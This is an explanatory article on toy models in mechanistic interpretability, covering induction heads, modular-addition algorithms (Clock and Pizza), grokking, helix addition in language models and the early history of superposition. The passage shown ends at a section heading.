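# Toy models in interpretability: the concepts they produced, and whether AI agents can design them

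## What a toy model is and what researchers use it for

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy model is a network, a data set or both, deliberately simplified so that people can fully work out what the network does. The term comes from physics. Toy models matter most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, because large language models are far too complex for anyone to analyse fully. Researchers first developed several of the ideas they now use to describe those large models by studying very small networks. More recently, people have given toy models to AI agents to analyse and have begun to ask whether an agent could invent a good one.

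### Networks without an answer key

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Toy models often use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain attention layers. At each word of a text, an attention layer brings in information from earlier words, and the activations determine how much it takes from each.

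A training procedure sets a model's weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the outputs fit the examples. People therefore specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation at any moment of training, which few sciences allow. They attribute the difficulty of understanding a model to its complexity, since it has billions of these numbers and none are labeled.

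Neurons are the obvious things to label, and some neurons in image-recognition networks do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour in connection with both.

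Researchers therefore mostly work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a direction in the space of activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each feature is a particular mixture of neurons, and the layer's activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is its strength. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, would explain polysemantic neurons, because the features cannot each have their own neuron.

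Suppose a method proposes ten thousand feature directions in a language model, each with a plausible label. Nobody can look up whether the list is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, name this lack of known "true features" as a key obstacle to improving such methods. A more basic problem is that the field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against committing to any of them too early. In a toy model, the correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth, is known because someone put the features there or derived the whole computation.

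### From magnets to networks

The model that physicists cite most often as a toy concerns magnetism. Iron stops being a permanent magnet above a certain temperature, and in 1920 Wilhelm Lenz proposed a drastically simple account of how magnets form, which he then gave to his student Ernst Ising as a thesis topic. In the Ising model, tiny magnets sit at the points of a lattice. Each points up or down, and each interacts only with its immediate neighbours: a pair has energy −J when the two agree and +J when they disagree. Everything else about iron is gone. de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, works through Ising's solution for magnets in a single line. With an outside field H and inverse temperature β, the magnetisation per site is

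sinh(βH) / √(sinh²(βH) + e^(−4βJ)),

taking each magnet's strength as 1. When the field goes to zero, so does this expression. The line never becomes a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

Ising wrongly expected the same failure in three dimensions. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls showed that on a two-dimensional lattice the little magnets do line up at low temperature. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017; the first author is Ising's son) recounts that many physicists of the late 1940s and 1950s still thought the model too unrealistic to describe magnetic materials. Later theory gave it a much larger role. Near the critical temperature, most microscopic detail stops mattering, and the three-dimensional model behaves like a class of systems that includes liquids as well as magnets. The model could therefore describe that behaviour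 without the chemistry, but restricting it to one dimension removed the effect Lenz wanted to explain. Nobody could have told from the one-dimensional solution alone which of these simplifications was harmless.

In the philosophy of science, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as strongly idealized models of actual phenomena that contain very few explanatory factors. They add that toy models lie at one end of a continuum, with no sharp boundary.

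Ziming Liu, who came to AI research from physics, adapts the term in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026). A physicist can simplify the model but not the phenomena. An AI researcher can control the network and its training data independently, so Liu writes "Model = Network + Data". Each can be simple or complex, and Liu counts every combination as a toy model except a complex network on complex data, which is the norm in modern AI. Most mathematical theory studies simple networks on simple data. A complex network on simple data, such as a full-scale language model on a carefully controlled artificial task, lets a researcher study one ability at a time. A simple network on complex data works like a traditional scientific hypothesis. If a network with a certain symmetry built in fits the data well, the data probably have that symmetry.

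The definition is broad. It covers both a very small transformer that reads ordinary, unsimplified text and a huge network that does a trivial task, whose internals may be no easier to understand than usual. Liu partly addresses this in an earlier essay, *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), where he calls fully understanding the toy the hardest step and complains that researchers tend to skip it.

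### Four uses

Some toy models are meant only to show that something can happen. The economist Thomas Schelling placed agents of two colours at random on a grid and let an agent move whenever fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours shared its colour. After a few rounds the grid was segregated. This refutes the claim that segregation requires strongly racist attitudes, but it leaves open how Chicago came to be segregated. Reutlinger and colleagues say that models like Schelling's provide "how-possibly" rather than "how-actually" understanding. Most existence proofs in interpretability also provide how-possibly understanding. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on invented data and showed directly that superposition occurs in them. They took this to suggest that it may also occur in practice, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

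A toy model can also supply a new concept. The Ising model began as a model of magnetism, but physicists found equivalent models in work on metal alloys and on gases that stick to solid surfaces, and came to see it as a general account of how units that only affect their neighbours can produce order over long distances. Patient exploration helps researchers find such concepts. Liu observes in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* that researchers usually drop a toy once it has produced the result they hoped for. He calls this a "supervised" use, after the term for training towards known answers, and instead recommends playing with the toy from every angle and recording whatever turns up. The work on superposition involved somewhat similar exploration, as Elhage and colleagues set out to understand cleanly interpretable neurons in larger models and found the toys surprisingly interesting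 in their own right.

A third use of toy models is testing a method where the answer is known. In neuroscience, for example, experimenters try to find out what a part of a brain does by silencing it and watching what changes. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in defence of toy models in neuroscience, describes a study of an artificial network with a single hidden neuron (one that is neither input nor output). Silencing one element at a time gave a false picture of how even this network worked. This can happen in any network where two connections can substitute for each other, because removing either one changes nothing and so both look useless. The researchers proposed silencing combinations of elements instead, and later applied that method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

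Interpretability has the same need. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider suite of networks with known explanations for checking techniques. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the true quality of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, can be computed only on synthetic models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a test on synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, a respectable score, but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Researchers could not have measured that recovery rate on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

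Failure on a toy model is stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favour. If a method fails on a toy, it is hard to see why the fault would go away in a bigger and messier network. A success may not carry over, because the toy is simpler and the result depends on how its designer chose to generate the data. For instance, the main synthetic set-up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes features occur independently of each other, which they don't in real networks.

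Finally, a toy can be simple enough for a theory to make exact predictions about it. A deep network with every nonlinear function removed is a product of weight matrices, W_L … W₂W₁x. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its training is still nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for how such networks train, under special assumptions about the data and the starting weights. The solutions predict that the network learns the components of its task one after another, strongest first, and experiments matched the solutions. Simon and colleagues connect this ordering with ordinary nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. They also acknowledge the limits of another solvable kind of network, which stays linear in its weights. It allows accurate predictions of test performance in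 its own regime, but it misses how real networks develop new features during training, and so tends to overestimate how much data they need.

### The objection, and how far Liu answers it

Liu reports the common criticism that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work there for quite different reasons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large real-world networks. Even The Transmitter, which argues for toy models, says that some phenomena emerge only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects across the layers of a deep visual network.

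A distinction from Reutlinger and colleagues sharpens the objection. A model of the solar system with only the sun and one planet is plainly false, but an astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and work out what difference they will make. Schelling's grid has no such theory behind it, so making it more realistic takes trial and error. Toy networks mostly lack such a theory too. Even Simon and colleagues, who believe that a theory of deep learning is on its way, describe it as only starting to emerge.

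Liu's answer is to do the trials in an orderly way, which he calls interpolation. The researcher builds a series of intermediate cases between the toy and the real model, changing one thing at a time. If the toy is fully understood and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and the researcher can learn what the difference is by finding that step. In one of his examples, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, showed an intriguing effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a small network on two-dimensional points, but a measurement that worked on the toy failed on the real model, and nobody could tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing the data to ten pictures, one for each class. In another project, the student's artificial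 data never behaved like the real data, until the group noticed that the real data had an adjustable parameter of their own and could be simplified by changing it.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies connections between features that are only by-products of superposition and add noise. A toy with 100 features in 20 dimensions reproduced the general pattern that Anthropic had seen in a small language model. But in the language model, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The toy lacked this important detail. The overlap appeared when the researchers gave the toy a more complicated task, but the toy no longer fully resembled the language model once they trained it to convergence. They asked readers to give everything in the note low confidence.

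Interpolation depends on being able to remove the simplifications one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* cites philosophers who deny this for some idealizations, which they say cannot be removed without dismantling the whole model. Interpolation also becomes expensive as the models get larger. Liu himself says in *What's the difference* (2026) that academic groups cannot afford to train the largest models, and he asks companies to publish at least the phenomena they see in theirs.

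In the same essay, Liu replies more generally that a phenomenon in a small network may become stronger in a large one, become weaker, or turn into something else. Critics focus on weakening, and Liu is betting on the other two. He adds that if everything turned out to weaken, he would side more firmly with the critics. An experiment can show whether a phenomenon strengthens or weakens. Transformation is harder to test, because if one effect in a small network may count as the origin of a different effect in a large one, nearly any outcome can count as a success unless somebody specifies the second effect beforehand. Liu also admits that he has no idea yet how to characterise the links between levels in general.

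The dispute is therefore hard to settle for toy models in general, and easier case by case. For each model, it helps to know what puzzle prompted it, since a model without a puzzle has nothing to explain. It also helps to know what the model leaves out, and whether the omission is harmless, like the chemistry, or changes the result, like the second dimension. The remaining questions are what new concept the model produced, which findings held in larger networks, and whether they held for the same reason.

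## Small transformers: induction heads and modular addition

A language model can learn a task from its prompt. Given a few English words paired with their French translations, it will translate the next word without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. By then researchers had begun to trace the circuits of an image-recognition network, but nobody had a comparable project for language models.

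*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) came from an Anthropic team that overlapped with the one behind the later superposition paper. The team wanted to reverse-engineer transformers in general, and started with the simplest ones that were useful to study. In-context learning turned out to be the ability they could explain best using these small models.

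### Attention without neurons

GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Elhage and colleagues removed every MLP and kept at most two attention layers. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team called their absence a major weakness of the work. In Liu's terms, they trained a simple network on complex data. Their models learned patterns in LaTeX and HTML code, and learned that "nes" is likely to follow "K" when "Israel" appeared earlier, as in "Knesset".

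A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. A model with no layers is just the product W_U W_E. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

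An attention layer consists of several heads, which work independently and add up their outputs. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector from the present token and compares it with a "key" vector from each token so far. The closer the match, the more weight that token receives, and the weights at each position add up to one. The head then takes a "value" vector from each token and averages them using these weights. If x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head's output at i is

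Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j,

where W_V produces the values and W_O writes the result back.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that an attention head does two separate things. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it does with the information there. Each pair of matrices matters only through its product. In a one-layer model, combining these products with the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key (QK) circuit gives how strongly the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and the output-value (OV) circuit gives how much attending to A raises the score of each possible next token C. A one-layer attention-only model is therefore a collection of rules of the form "A … B, then C", which the team called skip-trigrams, together with statistics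 on which token follows which.

This account explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither table links "in" to "mind". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors in the weights. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so they compared their understanding to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but there is far too much for anyone to take in.

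### How two heads continue a pattern

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied. They raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, at places where those tokens were plausible in general. This is a crude kind of in-context learning. The two-layer model had a better method, in which a second-layer head used the output of a first-layer head.

Take a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The mechanism has four steps.

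1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from every position to the one just before it and copies across which token was there. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, at the later "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the present token, "Mrs".
3. The same head computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Dursley" therefore stands for "Mrs", it matches the query, and the head attends to "Dursley".
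4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

In general, the two heads continue "A B … A" with "B". If A hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

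They later published a correction because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head was still as important as they had first reported, but the network was more complicated. Researchers have since used a toy induction model to test methods that decompose a network's weights.

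A single layer lacks the first step. Its key at "Dursley" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about the "Mrs" before it. A head could match the earlier "Mrs" instead, but copying from that position would only produce "Mrs" again.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this observation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision can solve the task on every text of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only as the logarithm of n, so a one-layer model has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one.

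The proof uses texts of the form e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, in which each f is an arbitrary 0 or 1, one of the e's is a question mark and the other e's are 0. The correct continuation is the f that follows the earlier question mark. In a single layer, each token contributes a term to a head's average that doesn't depend on the token's neighbours, so all the f's together can affect the answer only through a summary of roughly hmp bits. The same summary must give the right answer wherever the earlier question mark is, so it must preserve all k of the f's, and hmp cannot be much smaller than k. The theorem rules out a compact general solution in one layer, but not a one-layer model that handles short texts.

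### Induction heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

They first had to change the definition, because nobody could read the mechanism off the weights of a model with MLPs. They defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. Different mechanisms can satisfy this definition. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the team saw signs of another mechanism, in which an early head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the later head attends to the token right after it.

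Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and it usually falls as the model gets further into a text. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in small and large models alike. Induction heads formed in the same period. The exceptions were the one-layer models, which never formed induction heads and never improved much at in-context learning.

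Two changes that happen at the same time may only share a cause, so the team used the theory from the toy to design an experiment. If one-layer models fail because their keys carry no information about the preceding token, supplying that information should fix them. The team let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The toy had led to a correct prediction about networks with a different design, although these networks were also small.

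Removing heads from a trained model, which researchers call ablation, gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. But the team had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
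|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also gave examples from large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test on random tokens and also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current one, such as a month and then an animal. These heads seemed to match on meaning as well as on identical tokens. The researchers acknowledged a serious alternative, that heads may learn to combine in many ways at the same point in training and that the other combinations may matter more in a big model.

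### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Other researchers then found a different kind of head that contributes to in-context learning. They gave a model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and averaged one head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. With some heads, this restored much of the correct answer's probability. The inserted vector apparently encodes the task itself, and researchers call it a function vector.

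*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The two scores were still correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads may therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism.

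Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and leaving the top induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, so the toy model's conclusion held for small models but weakened with size.

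The two papers contradict each other less than it seems, because they measure different things. Olsson and colleagues noted that "in-context learning" can mean learning a task from a few examples, or "few-shot learning", but they chose to measure how much loss falls over the course of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Function-vector heads are therefore the main place to look for why a model can learn to translate from three examples, while induction heads are more useful for explaining why page two of a document is easier to predict than the first paragraph.

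Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected through training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism is a stepping stone to the more complex one. They acknowledge that some function-vector heads never scored high on induction, and they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

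Later work supports this division of labour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was ordinary, one had started with four layers and grown by copying them, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot learning, while removing induction heads did more to weaken the fall in loss over the course of a text. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the balance depends on how a model is built as well as on its size. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network.

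*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) extends the study of induction heads to *SpiritLM*, a model that handles both speech and text. It reports that disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores substantially reduced in-context learning. Half of the top 50 heads for each medium were specific to that medium. Yin and Steinhardt's warning about correlated heads applies here, since a head that is good at prefix matching may also contribute to in-context learning in some other way.

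MLPs, which the original toy left out, also matter for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers, with scores of 0.87 to 0.98, where a random head would get about 0.01. But removing the MLP in the same layer as the best induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head. In the smallest model, copying fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head, on the same scale.

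The concept of an induction head has therefore held up very well in larger models, at least as a description of behaviour. The mechanism in the two-layer toy model is probably not the only one that produces this behaviour. Induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but not in larger models if "in-context learning" means few-shot learning.

### Addition on a circle

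In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) simplified the data as well. They trained one complete transformer layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them.

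The puzzle was grokking, which other researchers had reported a year earlier. A network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on all others, as if it had memorised the answers. After a long period of further training with no visible progress, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent. In this case, the rise came after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

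Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the final network. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and represents b in the same way. The attention layer and the MLP then combine them according to two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

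sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens exactly when c is the correct remainder.

Modulus 5 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are 72 degrees apart on the circle, so a = 3 is at 216 degrees and b = 4 is at 288. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities combine these into (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point at 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. The score for each candidate c is cos(2π(7−c)/5). The second column below gives these scores, and the third gives those for k = 2, which places the numbers around the circle in a different order.

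| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each column peaks at c = 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The sum shows why a network would use several values of k, called frequencies. Wrong answers that score fairly well at one frequency score badly at another. With 113 numbers on the circle, the network needs several frequencies because the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores about 0.998.

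The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

Ablations provided a stricter test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the output was noise. Blocking the ten directions through which the MLP passes on the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the score of about 4.7 for a network that gives every answer the same probability. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such thorough checks, which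 were possible only because the network was so small.

### What happens during grokking

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the visible performance stays flat. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it measures how well the new algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should not affect memorised answers, so a rise in excluded loss means the network is coming to depend on the new algorithm.

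The measures divide training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorises, and excluded loss falls along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, the network builds the trigonometric algorithm. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but the ordinary losses on training examples and new ones barely move. Between about 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers disappear, and performance on new examples jumps only in this phase.

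Weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, drives this. The trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so once both fit the data, weight decay pushes the network towards it. The apparent leap was the end of this long, gradual process. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and didn't happen at all without some form of regularisation.

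This is an advance on merely observing grokking, but a limited one. Both measures depend on frequencies that the researchers learned by analysing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues said that the measures are specific to small networks on one task, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that they could not predict when a jump would come. Researchers can look for hidden progress in large models too, but to use these two losses they would first have to find the algorithm that the model is going to learn.

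*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for modulus 113 and extended it from modular addition to other groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. But the experiments on another modulus raised doubts about how general the trigonometric algorithm was, even for addition.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar small networks on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*, which is easy with attention because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both depend on the input. They asked what would happen if the attention weights were constant. The network would then have to rely on ReLU neurons, which are poorly suited to multiplication but can easily compute an absolute value,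 since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The constant-attention network still placed the numbers on circles, but it used the point halfway between a and b. Take modulus 5 again. The midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies at 72 degrees and a distance of 0.31. These directions are exactly opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every pair with the same remainder falls on the same line, and each remainder has its own. The network only needs to find out which line is nearest, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The score for c becomes

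|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. Because of the first factor, the Pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a lower score for some sums than for others. The score is 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, whereas the Clock would give 1 for both. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the algorithm barely distinguishes between the lines.

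This difference made the two algorithms easy to distinguish. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with constant attention, but not in the network with ordinary attention. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75. Accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

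Zhong and colleagues then moved step by step from constant to ordinary attention. Ziming Liu, one of the paper's two lead authors, later recommended this kind of interpolation for linking toy models to real ones. The networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms as attention strength and width changed. Many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used solutions with no circles.

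All these networks learned the same task from the same data, so we can't tell from the task or from good performance which algorithm a network uses. The Clock correctly described one network, but a small change in design made it wrong for the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. The two can differ in their steps and still follow the same plan. But claims about what "all" networks share need careful wording, because a more abstract description gives less detail about any particular neuron.

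### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized language models add and found that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix. (Tegmark was also an author of the pizza paper.) A helix goes round like a circle but also advances steadily, so it can represent both the repeating patterns in numbers and their overall size. It was far from obvious that circles would appear in these models, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and nobody trains a language model specifically to add modulo 113.

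They proposed that the models add by a version of the Clock algorithm, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b and gets the answer from it. They used these helices to model the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and the inputs to single neurons, and they tested the account by intervening on the models. The helix had a strong causal role in addition and subtraction, and it also played a part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

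This is a surprisingly good result for a toy with such an artificial task. The idea that a network can represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation carried over to models that had learned arithmetic from text, although the circle had become a helix. The explanation is less complete than the toy's, because an account of how a language model adds leaves nearly everything else in the model unexplained. The pizza networks also show that changing the attention in a one-layer network can change how it adds, so three models are too few to show how language models in general do it.

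## Superposition: how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

Most neurons in the network that added numbers modulo 113 followed a simple formula. Neurons in language models are rarely this simple. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, though the same layer often contains neurons that respond to only one. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers found that the share of polysemantic neurons grew in the later layers.

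A shortage of dimensions could explain this. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If 5,000 features would be useful, the network must either leave out 4,000 of them or use directions that overlap. Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argued that the benefit of storing more features often outweighs the interference, because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

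Two facts from mathematics made the idea plausible. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, engineers reconstruct a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements, provided most of the numbers are zero.

### An idea older than the toy model

The idea of superposition predates the 2022 paper. The earliest reference Elhage and colleagues know of is work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings. A word like "bank" has several meanings but only one vector, and Arora's group suggested that this vector is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the group proved an approximate version of this for a mathematical model of how text is generated, and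 recovered the separate meanings from real embeddings. Gabriel Goh later explored the idea in other kinds of embedding.

A second line of work began when researchers studying image-recognition networks kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. A natural guess was that the activity of other neurons shows which one is present. In the 2020 Circuits project, Chris Olah and others developed this guess into the "superposition hypothesis". The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* traced the hypothesis only to the Circuits project, and a later version also credited Arora and Goh. In 2019, Brian Cheung and colleagues had used "superposition" in a different sense, for storing several complete models in one set of weights.

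Nobody had yet clearly demonstrated superposition, because nobody could count the features of a real network. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up their own features.

### A network that has to compress its input

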